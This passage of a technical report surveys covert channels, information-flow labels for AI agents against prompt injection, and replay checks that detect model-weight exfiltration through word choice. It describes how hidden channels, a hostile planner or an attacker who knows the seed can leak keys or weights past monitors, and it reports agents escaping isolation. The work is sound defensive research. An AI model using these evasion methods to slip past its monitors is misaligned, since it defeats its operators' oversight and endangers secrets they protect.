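All of them waste some capacity, and Proctor and Neumann doubted that a practical general-purpose processor could use them for every resource it shares. They therefore proposed giving each level its own processors. Special network interfaces would keep the levels on separate frequency bands, and special disk drives would let High read Low's files on a schedule that High could not influence. Nobody had built such a drive. Their case also relied on processors being cheap, and the processors that run large AI models are expensive.

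Even with this design, a hostile program could hide data in a file that someone legitimately releases to Low, so Proctor and Neumann wanted a person to carry out some critical step of every release. Every report that a model writes for Low readers would need such a release.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, argued the opposite, that many practical systems can never be rid of covert channels because they have to be reliable. Suppose a Low payroll program sends a High program a request to calculate pay, then resets the week's hours to zero. The Low program needs confirmation that the request arrived, and the High program can pass information down by varying when it replies. If the designers remove the reply and a request is lost, the hours are erased before the pay is calculated. NIST's guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-31(2) Maximum Bandwidth*, likewise says that eliminating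 covert channels completely usually reduces performance a great deal.

### Why size protects weights but not keys

A limit on a channel's rate, like a limit on the length of answers, protects large secrets better than small ones. At one bit per second, a one-terabyte file of weights (8 × 10¹² bits) would take about 250,000 years to leak, while a 256-bit encryption key would take a little over four minutes. The table gives the times for other rates and secrets, counting eight bits per character of text.

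| Secret | 0.1 bits/s | 1 bit/s | 100 bits/s | 10,000 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 terabyte | 2.5 million years | 250,000 years | 2,500 years | 25 years |
| Research idea, one page of 3,000 characters | 2.8 days | 6.7 hours | 4 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| Instruction, 100 characters | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 8 seconds | under 0.1 seconds |
| Encryption key, 256 bits | 43 minutes | 4 minutes | 2.6 seconds | 0.03 seconds |

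Gligor made the same comparison with the secrets of 1993. At 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the Orange Book's "high" rate, a channel would leak about 18 images an hour from an archive of 10,000 satellite images, less than 0.2% of the total. Gligor judged the threat negligible. Another system used 64-bit keys that stayed in use for an eight-hour session. A channel at the supposedly harmless rate of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which a key would take longer than a session to leak.

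Operators can replace keys before a slow channel has finished sending them, but not a research idea, and the idea that made a training run succeed may be worth nearly as much to a competitor as the weights. Covert channels can also carry instructions into a system, and a hundred characters could redirect an agent. Gligor noted that covert channels threaten integrity as well as secrecy, and gave the similar example of an untrusted user who secretly controls a program that prints cheques.

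A channel can leak a short secret even if its capacity is zero. Moskowitz and Kang imagined a channel whose first bit takes one unit of time to send and in which each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Its long-run rate is zero, yet it delivers four bits without error in 15 units. They proposed also judging channels by a "small message criterion", which specifies the length of the message that may leak, in how much time and how accurately. For AI systems, this suggests separate limits for weights and for keys, since a single rate cannot suit both.

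The protection that size gives to weights also has limits. Gligor warned that channels can work in parallel, and a large AI service runs many copies of a model at once. A million copies, each sending a different part of the weights at one bit per second, would send a terabyte in about three months. Ordinary output can also carry data much faster than the channels that worried the evaluators. At 50 units of text a second, the chatbot in the earlier calculation could carry up to 830 bits per second in its wording alone.

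### What a monitor can enforce

Operators who cannot close every channel might hope to catch leaks by watching what the system does. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) determines what can be achieved by monitors that observe a program one step at a time and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Reference monitors and firewalls both work this way.

A monitor can observe only the current run, up to the present moment. It can therefore enforce a rule only if each run can be judged without reference to what the program would have done in other runs. Every violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps, and no later step can undo it. Rules that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, which state that some particular bad thing never happens, and Schneider proved that monitors can enforce only rules of this kind.

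Access control is a safety property because it requires that a bad thing, access without permission, never happens. A rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file is also a safety property. The monitor for that rule needs only two states, "has not read a file" and "has read a file", and it blocks every message in the second.

Secure information flow is not a safety property, because whether a secret affects an output depends on what the output would have been in another run with a different secret. Schneider observed that monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule that implies secure flow. The ban on sending after reading is such a rule if messages are the only way out, but it also stops a program from reading a secret file and then sending a harmless greeting. The Bell-LaPadula rule against writing down likewise blocks some harmless writes in order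 to prevent leaks.

### Two runs that differ only in the secret

Suppose an agent working at High reads a file that records whether an agency will renew a supplier's contract. It writes a summary for High readers and sends Low a short notice that the summary exists. A reviewer has approved two wordings of the notice. Two versions of the agent behave as follows:

| | Secret is "renew" | Secret is "cancel" |
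|---|---|---|
| Honest agent sends | "The summary is ready." | "The summary is ready." |
| Leaking agent sends | "The summary is ready." | "The summary is complete." |

When the secret is "renew", the two agents produce identical logs. Each reads the file, writes the summary and sends an approved notice, so no examiner can tell from the log which agent produced it. The log of the leaking agent's other run doesn't reveal the leak either, because an honest agent might always write "complete". An examiner can detect the leak only by comparing the leaking agent's two runs and seeing that the notice changed when nothing but the secret did.

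Clarkson and Schneider (2009) generalized this difference in *Hyperproperties*. Let *T* be the set of all runs a system can produce. An ordinary property is a set *P* of acceptable runs, and the system satisfies it if every run in *T* is also in *P*, written *T* ⊆ *P*. A *hyperproperty* is a set **H** of acceptable systems, each represented by its set of runs, and the system satisfies it if *T* ∈ **H**. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because it requires that, for every run in *T*, *T* also contains a run without High's inputs that looks the same to Low.

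They illustrated the consequences with a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a rule that the *possible* outputs must not depend on the secret. A second system that always outputs the secret breaks this rule, even though every one of its runs was also a possible run of the first. A developer can therefore make a secure system insecure just by removing some of its behaviour.

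*Observational determinism* requires that any two runs that look the same to Low at the start continue to look the same, so two runs are enough to show that a system breaks it. If a rule only requires certain runs to be possible, no finite set of runs can show that a system breaks it, because a required run may exist that nobody has observed.

Clarkson and Schneider also showed how to prove that a program follows rules that a fixed number of runs can refute. For observational determinism, the prover treats two copies of the program as one larger program and shows that their Low outputs never differ. This turns the problem into proving a safety property of the pair, which established methods can do. The proof covers every possible secret, not just those that someone tested. But people must be able to reason about the program, which is hard when it is a model with billions of weights.

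Two runs of a language model are also hard to compare because the model normally picks its words partly at random, so two notices may differ by chance. If the operator can fix the random choices, a single pair of notices that differ proves that the secret affected the wording. Otherwise examiners have to compare frequencies. If the agent writes "ready" 50% of the time with one secret and 60% with the other, they need roughly 400 runs with each secret to detect the difference reliably. Each notice then carries less than a hundredth of a bit on average, but an agent that sends thousands of them could still reveal a short secret.

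### Claims that a log can support

A log can prove that a forbidden act took place. If the records show an agent emailing a secret file to an outside address, that one run is enough to establish a violation. The absence of such a record is weaker evidence that no violation occurred. Schneider warned that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the monitor must cover them all and be protected from tampering by the program. An AI agent that can run code may have more ways to send a message than its developers have listed.

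A log of what a model read can support a stronger claim. If the model never received a secret during a run, and neither its weights nor any saved notes depend on that secret, the model cannot have leaked it in that run, openly or covertly. This holds even for a hostile model, as it does with retrieval filtered by clearance. The claim depends on a complete record of the inputs, including system messages and tool results, and on knowing what went into training.

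A log can also put an upper limit on how much information got out. Suppose the agent in the example sends one notice an hour for 20 hours, and each notice has one of two wordings. The wordings carry at most 20 bits in total. If the agent also chooses the second at which it sends each notice, it has 3,600 choices, which add about 11.8 bits per notice. The total is then about 256 bits, enough for an encryption key. An operator can bring the limit back to 20 bits by holding every notice until the end of the hour, provided Low can observe nothing else.

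Some limits apply across many runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into several shares, and an outsider needs all of them to reconstruct it. Each run may safely output one share, so an auditor has to read the logs together to discover that the system has released them all. A cap on the total amount a model sends to one customer also has to be checked across conversations, because otherwise the customer could evade it by starting a new one.

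Finally, a sufficiently detailed log lets examiners create the missing second run. It must record the exact inputs, the version of the weights, the results of every tool call and, if possible, the random choices. Examiners can then change the secret, keep everything else the same and see whether the output changes. If the model is supposed to report some facts from a secret file, they must keep those facts fixed and change only the rest. A difference in what Low can see shows that protected information affected it, but a match rules out such an effect only for the secrets and situation tested.

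## Experiments: labelling what AI agents read and do

A record of what an agent has read can also be used while the agent is running, to decide what it may do next. Since 2025 several research groups have built agents that do this with information-flow control, which tracks labels through the agent's work and blocks actions that would break the flow rules. Most of these groups wanted to stop prompt injection. They measured how many attacks got through and how much ordinary work the agents could still do.

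### How labels follow data through an agent

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft. FIDES gives each piece of data a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it, and an integrity label, which is either "trusted" or "untrusted". When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result is untrusted if either piece was. This applies Denning's rule for combined data to both labels.

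In an ordinary agent, the surrounding program runs each tool call and adds the result to the conversation. Costa and colleagues add three steps:

1. A wrapper around each tool attaches labels to whatever the tool returns.
2. The program combines those labels with the label of the conversation. The model's next output takes the combined label, since nobody can tell precisely which parts of the conversation influenced it.
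3. Before running a tool call, the program compares the call's labels with a fixed rule for that tool, and runs or blocks the call accordingly.

The model takes no part in the third step, so planted text that deceives the model does not change the rule. The two main rules are *trusted action*, which allows a call only if the conversation that produced it contains nothing untrusted, and *permitted flow*, which allows a message only if every recipient may read everything that went into it.

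Suppose Ana asks an agent to compare her firm's draft price list with a competitor's web page and email the result to her colleague Ben. Only Ana and Ben may read the price list. Anybody could have planted text on the web page.

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the conversation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her request | Anyone may read; trusted | Anyone may read; trusted |
| The agent reads the price list | Ana and Ben; trusted | Ana and Ben; trusted |
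| The agent reads the web page | Anyone may read; untrusted | Ana and Ben; untrusted |

The model then tries to email a summary to Ben. The permitted flow rule allows this because Ben may read the price list, but the trusted action rule blocks it because the web page has made the conversation untrusted. If planted text had caused the model to try to email the price list to a stranger, both rules would have blocked the message.

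Requiring both rules therefore blocks the email to Ben as well. An operator who accepts either rule allows that email and still stops the one to the stranger, but this looser policy leaves a gap. The agent may send the price list to anyone after reading it and before opening the web page, because the conversation is still trusted at that point. Costa and colleagues argue that such a release can be assumed to be intentional because no outsider has influenced the conversation.

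### One model plans and another reads

Reading a single untrusted page restricts everything the agent does afterwards. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models to avoid this. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and can call tools, but does not see untrusted text. A second, isolated model reads that text but cannot call tools. The surrounding program stores the text in a named variable, and the planner handles only the name.

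In Ana's case, the planner requests the web page and receives a variable name. It uses the isolated model to compare the page with the price list, and the summary goes into a second variable. The planner then emails the contents of that variable to Ben. The decision to send an email and the choice of recipient come from a trusted conversation, and the operator can allow an untrusted message body. Planted text may still spoil the summary, for instance by making the isolated model return an empty one, but it can't redirect the email.

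FIDES uses this design, and so does CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in the same year. CaMeL's planner writes a complete program from the user's request. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), an interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. FIDES plans one step at a time and hides only data that would raise the label of the conversation. Its planner can also read the data hidden in a variable, but doing so puts tighter limits on its later calls.

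The split works best when the same sequence of tool calls works for any data, as in summarising three emails and sending the summary to a colleague. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-independent. Creating a calendar event if one of the emails proposes a meeting is data-dependent, because the planner needs information from untrusted text to choose its next step. FIDES can limit that information to one bit by restricting the isolated model's output to yes or no.

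### The first results

Most of the tests use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. It combines these tasks with attacks planted in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and an attacker who knew which tools the agent had. An ordinary agent carried out 152 of the planted instructions. With the rules switched on, no attack broke them, whether or not the agent had FIDES's extra mechanisms. The agents differed in how much work they could still do, and the table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

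| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no rules | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With the rules on, FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent. The lead grew to 16 points with o1, which is better at step-by-step reasoning and handled the variables more reliably. FIDES also failed some tasks with the rules off, because GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the isolated model. The extra calls to the isolated model take time and computing, which Costa and colleagues had not tried to reduce.

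CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) later ran CaMeL with four 2026 models on the 21 Slack tasks. Depending on the model, it completed 13 to 17 tasks with its policies off, but only 4 to 6 with its policies on. Slack is a hard case for this design because 43% of its tasks are data-dependent, compared with 5% of the office tasks, by Costa and colleagues' classification.

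### Counting human approvals

Comparing a restricted agent with an unrestricted one may be unfair to the restricted one. Many commercial agents ask a person to approve any action with serious consequences, so their high completion rates depend on human work that the benchmark does not count. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let each agent ask for approval whenever a rule would have blocked a call, and counted the requests.

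The paper's own agent, Prudentia, is FIDES with a planner that is given the rules and labels. The agent must justify opening a variable before doing so. It can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of untrusted data, which relabels it as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

With the model o3-mini on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent that asked for approval before every consequential action completed 24.3% of the tasks without needing any. Adding labels alone raised this to 35.5%, while FIDES reached 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over the whole benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). No attack succeeded, partly because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would spot and refuse any harmful request. They acknowledge that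 frequent requests can lead people to approve without thinking.

They also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark of 84 cases in which an agent uses simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Planted text diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and the model, and never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia needed no approvals, took about as many steps as the ordinary agent and completed at least as many tasks, because the planted text could not affect its planner. The tasks suited Prudentia well because they involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, neither of which requires the planner to read untrusted text.

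### Agents that keep results between requests

An agent with a memory can read planted text one day and act on it later. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who has an agent fetch an invoice and tells it to pay the next day. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, the agent can follow the user's instructions exactly and still pay the attacker.

SPA stores each result with its labels and shows later planners only a description of it. The planner writes a complete plan in a small special-purpose language, and a checker works out the labels of every step before any tool runs. If a step depends on a condition, the checker adds the label of the condition's data to that step. If the plan fails the check, the request ends and the planner cannot try again.

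Girrens and Wang tested SPA with the small model GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo and on their own version of it, which splits each task into several requests.

| Benchmark and setting | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, label checks off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| AgentDojo, label checks on | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Several requests, label checks off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| Several requests, label checks on | 0.2% | 35.3% |

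Fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks on the original benchmark, leaving four successes in 949 attack runs. All four were in banking, where a plan fixed in advance can still pass on an attacker's account number. The label checks stopped these too, but reduced completed work by 24 percentage points. The attack was a weak test of what the checks are for because, as Girrens and Wang note, it hardly tests delayed attacks through memory.

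### Requests for private data

Agents can also leak private data without any planted instructions, when they misjudge a request for it. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that held one person's private records and dealt with another person who wanted them. They devised three new kinds of request and ran 105 scenarios three times each. An agent with detailed written instructions about consent leaked 44% to 76% of the sensitive items, depending on the kind of request.

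The paper's own system, FlowSeal, uses ordinary program code to intercept every outgoing message. If the agent has read private records and the recipient has no permission to see them, a separate model compares the message with the records and labels the message "safe" or "blocked". FlowSeal reduced leakage to between 0.5% and 2.3%. With FlowSeal, the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% with the consent instructions and 75.9% with the best of the other defences. FlowSeal raised the cost of a run from about 9 cents to 11 cents and increased the running time by 37%.

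FlowSeal was also overcautious. In scenarios where the owner of the records would have agreed to share them if asked, its agents shared 33% of the items, compared with at least 61% under the other defences. This was mainly because FlowSeal's agents asked for consent less often.

### Typed programs and a proof

CaMeL's planner writes its programs in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the language's flexible features make strong guarantees about information flow difficult. Zhou and colleagues chose Haskell, where a program's type states both what it returns and which outside effects it may have. In their system, ELBA, the developer specifies a type and the model writes a program, which runs only if it has that type. A program may start further agents, which must obey the same or stricter restrictions.

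Types can enforce many kinds of policy. In one test, agents searched for computer science papers and wrote a list of citations. The types allowed ELBA's agent to write only entries from a trusted database. None of its 925 citations was false, while an ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002.

Zhou and colleagues handled information flow with an existing Haskell library whose labels rise as a program reads data. With its policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL. It took about three times as long as CaMeL because it calls the model again as new data arrives.

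None of AgentDojo's 105 Slack attacks worked on any of the four models, even with the policies off, so the benchmark could not show whether the policies stopped attacks. Zhou and colleagues therefore changed the test so that whenever one of ELBA's subordinate agents read planted instructions, it lost its real task and had only the attacker's. Over 735 runs per model, 16% to 42% of the attacks then succeeded without the policies, and none succeeded with them. The policies also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 67–76% to 40–48%.

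In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) defined a small formal language for programs that prompt a model, branch a conversation or clear it. They proved a form of noninterference for the language that does not cover what an observer might learn from whether a program finishes. They tried the language on one worked example from CaMeL, in which planted text misled an ordinary agent but not the two-model version. They left benchmarks to later work, so there are no attack or completion rates to compare with those of the other systems.

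### When labels spread too far

A conversation's label can only rise, and the experiments show the loss of usefulness that critics of the high-water mark would have predicted. Adding rules to an ordinary agent reduced the share of Slack tasks it completed from 93% to 20%. With SPA's checks on, more than half of the runs on the original benchmark ended in a rejected plan, usually because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input. When Shim and colleagues replaced FlowSeal's checking model with a rule that blocked every message to a recipient without permission, the agent completed no tasks. When they let every such message through, it completed 79% and leaked 25% of the items. Nearly all of FlowSeal's usefulness, and its low leakage, therefore depend on the exception to its flow rule.

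**Finer labels.** A single label for a whole email is needlessly coarse, because a mail server can often verify the sender's address even though anyone could have written the body. FIDES labels each field separately and hides only the untrusted ones, which accounts for part of its lead over the ordinary agent. This can produce odd results, as in one banking task where the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged by the amount, a trusted field, without opening the untrusted description, so the rules allowed the change.

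**Measured influence.** Not every message in a conversation affects the next output. In 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues proposed finding the messages that influenced an answer, generating the answer again from those alone, and giving the new answer their combined label. Costa and colleagues report that the new answers are of similar quality and can have less restrictive labels. A new answer cannot quote a message that was left out, but the choice of which messages to leave out depended on all of them, so it may still reveal a little about the omitted ones.

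**Controlled exceptions.** Endorsement and FlowSeal's checking model are both controlled exceptions. FIDES can also label data by how much information it can carry, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but not free text. A single yes or no is too short to contain a planted instruction, but it may be enough to decide whether a payment goes ahead, and many answers together can carry more information. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark runs because few of the tasks needed it, so its benefit is unmeasured. Prudentia has no general option for declassification, because whether someone should release private data depends too much on the situation. Its users separately approve each message that would release such data.

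Every exception adds a person or program to the trusted computing base, as Bell's trusted subjects did. A user who endorses a long document may overlook an instruction hidden in it, and the agent can then follow that instruction without asking again.

### If the planner is hostile

FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia defend the planner against other people's text and assume that the planner is trustworthy. Shim and colleagues assume that the agent would not leak on purpose, and Girrens and Wang exclude alignment failures that arise independently of information flow. The Bell-LaPadula rules instead assume that the program holding the secret may be a Trojan horse. Security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities take this older view in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). They want guarantees that hold even if a model has its own aims or a backdoor from training, and they mention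 agents that broke out of their isolation in an OpenAI evaluation.

The simplest guarantee is that a forbidden tool call will not run, whatever the model outputs, if a fixed program outside the model decides on every call. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) states this as a theorem and limits it to authorisation, so an agent that is allowed to send email can still send a harmful one. The guarantee also requires the program to be correct and impossible to bypass, and a hostile planner may attack the program.

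The permitted flow rule also still works unless something overrides it. A planner that has read Ana's price list cannot email it to a stranger, because everything the planner writes has the price list's label. Under the looser policy, which allows an action that satisfies either rule, the planner could send the stranger the price list before opening any untrusted page, because the trusted action rule would allow it. Kolluri and colleagues use this looser policy for tools that send data out.

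The trusted action rule does not protect against a hostile planner, because "trusted" describes what the planner has read, not the planner itself. A hostile planner that had read only Ana's request could still choose the wrong recipient or delete the wrong file. SPA has the same weakness, because values the planner writes into a plan inherit the trust level of the user's request. An account number the planner made up would be trusted as if the user had supplied it. The operator could label the planner untrusted, but every consequential action would then need a person's approval.

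Leaks through an agent's choice of actions are harder to stop. FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which covers the data inside tool calls but not what an observer can infer from the choice and order of calls. An honest planner might leak a little this way by accident, and a hostile one could do so systematically. Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference as too restrictive because it would in effect forbid any call with publicly visible results after the agent had read something secret. This restriction is the Bell-LaPadula rule against writing down. SPA comes closer to noninterference. Its planner cannot encode stored records or tool results that it has never seen, and the checker labels any step that depends on a secret condition. SPA does not cover lower-level side channels.

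FlowSeal's interceptor would still examine every message from a hostile agent, but its checking model has to recognise private information in the text. Glukhov and colleagues' argument about filters applies here because an agent that shared a code with the recipient could disguise a leak as an unrelated message.

Two of the 2026 systems have proofs that assume nothing about the model's intentions. Zhou and colleagues treat the model as an arbitrary function that writes programs, and show that any property the language guarantees for all well-typed programs also holds when the model writes some of them. Their theorem concerns sets of runs, so it can cover noninterference if the language enforces it. Garby and colleagues assume only that the model always gives the same reply to the same conversation, and leave random replies to future work. Both results are much closer to what Bell and LaPadula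 wanted, but they guarantee only that the agent obeys the policy. ELBA's policy lowers an agent's privileges when the agent reads untrusted data, so a hostile top-level agent that has read none keeps all of the user's privileges. The forced-compromise test did not cover this case, because it corrupted only subordinate agents.

None of these systems gives the model's weights their own label, and FIDES explicitly treats the model as public. If an agent ran on secret weights, everything it sent outside would need the same kind of exception as a public chatbot's replies.

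### Limits of the benchmarks

A score of zero successful attacks with the rules on mostly confirms that the software applies the rules. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its rules on, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after inspection because they had not broken the policy. The excluded attacks included some that changed the agent's text but not its actions, and such text could still mislead a user. Costa and colleagues also chose the labels to match the test, marking a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A real office has no list of where attacks will appear, and planted text in a field wrongly marked as trusted would reach the planner.

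The attacks are also fixed, while a determined adversary studies the defence and tries again. Kolluri and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which such adaptive attacks bypassed 12 defences that rely on a model's training, its instructions or a filter. Zhou and colleagues warn against reading much into their models' perfect record, since OpenAI's automated attacker consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. Better wording will not get an attacker past a fixed rule, but it may still deceive the person who endorses a document, the model that declares a message safe, or whoever wrote the policy. AgentDojo has no human users to deceive and does not let an attacker tamper with the labels, so its results do not show how often such failures occur.

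## Measurements: how much leaks from a running model

Label checks on an agent's actions are of little use if an attacker controls the server that runs the model. Such an attacker can read the weights and could leak them through the answers the server has to keep sending to customers. The earlier limit for a public chatbot assumed that an answer carries as much information as its length allows. Researchers have since measured how far checking the answers can lower that limit. Others have measured what information leaks through the packet sizes and response times of AI services, and what passes from one model to another in training data that looks harmless.

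### Replaying answers on a trusted machine

*Steganography* is the hiding of a message in ordinary-looking material, such as the wording of a chatbot's answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed a way to limit it even if the attacker has full control of the server. A language model's choice of words looks random, but the program that picks each unit of text uses numbers calculated from a starting value, the *seed*. Given the same weights, the same text so far and the same seed, an honest server should pick the same unit every time. An attacker who wants the wording to carry a message has to pick different ones. The check works as follows:

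1. A gateway outside the attacker's control logs every question, answer and seed.
2. An isolated server with a trusted copy of the model takes a random sample of the answers and works out what an honest server would have picked at each position.
3. Security staff investigate answers that differ too much.

The isolated server processes each question and its finished answer in a single pass, which is several times faster than generating the answer again. A small sample can be enough, because if 1% of answers hide something, 460 randomly chosen answers have a 99% chance of including at least one that does.

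Rinberg and colleagues' check changes nothing between the two runs, unlike tests that change a secret to see whether the output changes, so it shows only whether the server ran the model faithfully. They exclude the case where someone has trained the weights to hide data in answers, which the check would pass because an honest replay would reproduce the leak.

### Why honest replays differ, and what that lets through

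Computers round the results of calculations, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ in its last digits from *a* + (*b* + *c*). A busy server processes requests in groups, and group size affects the order of the additions. This rarely matters, but if the two leading candidates for the next unit of text score 7.312 and 7.311, rounding may swap them. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 5% of the points they compared, the answers continued in more than one way. For the smaller model Llama-3.1-8B, run on their own machine, the figure was 0.2%.

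The replay has to accept either candidate in a near-tie, or honest servers would constantly set off alarms. An attacker can leak data past the check only through these choices. If the check accepts *k* units at some position, the choice among them carries at most log₂*k* bits. Suppose an answer of 500 units contains ten near-ties between two candidates, and the check accepts only one unit at every other position. The answer can carry at most 10 bits past the check, compared with about 8,300 if the attacker could choose every unit freely from a vocabulary of 100,000.

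In practice the check is somewhat more permissive. It estimates how likely an honest server was to pick each unit, given the seed, and accepts the likely ones. It marks an unlikely unit as "suspicious" if it is among the model's top few candidates and "dangerous" otherwise. With a cut-off at the top eight, a suspicious unit can carry at most 3 bits.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 500 prompts with answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited an attacker to less than 0.5% of the data they could leak if they chose every token freely, so stealing the weights would take more than 200 times as long.

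The paper's abstract puts the rate of false alarms below 10⁻², or 1%, but its introduction puts it at 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The charts plot the rate in per cent, so the abstract probably omits a per cent sign. The rate applies to each unit of text, so at 1% nearly every honest answer of 500 units would contain a false alarm, compared with about one in 20 at 0.01%.

The assumed daily traffic also differs within the paper. It is "1000Gb" in the introduction, which would normally mean 1,000 gigabits, or 125 gigabytes, but one terabyte in a chart. Only the terabyte figure fits the paper's example, in which a one-terabyte model takes about a day to leak without the check and more than 200 days with it. At 1,000 gigabits a day, the leak would take eight days without the check and over four years with it.

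The limit holds only if the attacker cannot alter the log, the isolated server or the seeds, or predict which answers the server will sample. The log, server, seeds and sampling process are therefore part of the trusted computing base. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no *side channel*, an unintended physical or timing signal that leaks information.

### A test that operators can read after every answer

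A test that wrongly flags 0.01% of the units of text it checks would raise about seven false alarms over 250 honest answers totaling about 70,000 units. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a test that operators can read after every answer, for as long as they like, with at most a 1% chance that it ever raises a false alarm.

The test records whether an answer contains a mismatch with the replay, and whether the mismatch was too large to be a plausible near-tie, at seven levels of strictness. A sample of 125 honest answers sets an upper limit on how often each kind of mismatch should occur. The test works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that mismatches will be more frequent than the limit. If the server is honest, the gambler can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever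 reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the betting goes on. Allowing another 1 in 200 for the chance that the limits were set too low raises the bound to 1%.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of 250 answers for each model and type of attack. The table shows the share of runs in which the test raised an alarm and, in brackets, the leak rate in bits per unit of text.

| Model | Honest answers with a mismatch | Attacker without the seed | Attacker with the seed, slowest leak | Attacker with the seed, fastest leak |
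|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.2% | 100% (0.105) | 0% (0.007) | 100% (0.036) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87.2% | 100% (0.159) | 0% (0.010) | 1.7% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.2% | 100% (0.183) | 5.6% (0.010) | 100% (0.047) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.8% | 100% (0.120) | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.030) |

No honest run set off an alarm. The test typically caught an attacker who didn't know the seed within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could make the deviations look much more like honest error, and nearly always escaped detection on two of the four models. Both have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which sends each unit of text through only some of the model's parts. Honest mismatches were three to four times as frequent in these models as in the other two, which made the attacker's deviations harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to conclude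 that the design is responsible.

The attacker on Qwen3-30B-A3B sent about 2,100 bits in 250 answers, at 0.030 bits per unit, without setting off an alarm. That is enough for eight 256-bit encryption keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such rates may slow the theft of weights enough but do not prevent the theft of small secrets.

They also tested the classification from Rinberg and colleagues as an alarm that goes off at the first "dangerous" unit. It went off in every honest run and never caught the attacker without the seed. The comparison is a little unfair, since Rinberg and colleagues had left operators to decide how to combine the evidence from many units. Their limit on capacity also still holds, because it counts what an attacker can send in units that the check only marks as suspicious.

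### From one server to a whole cluster

A leak of 0.5% of capacity can still be fast if the service is large enough. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), the limit appears as a rate for an entire data centre. A free choice from the vocabulary of Qwen3-30B-A3B carries about 17 bits, and 0.5% of that is roughly 0.1 bits per unit of text. For a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 units a second, the rate is

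200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At 40 megabits per second, a one-terabyte model would leak in under three days. Without the replay check, the same cluster could send it in about 20 minutes.

The 200 days in the earlier example and the three days here come from the same measurement, but this cluster would produce roughly 150 terabytes of text a day instead of one. Cankaya and colleagues describe their figure as a worst case, in which every chip is fully occupied answering customers and the attacker controls every answer. The attacker's partners would also have to receive all those answers, which means posing as most of the service's customers. The estimate is most useful as a warning that a percentage must be multiplied by the traffic to show how much could leak.

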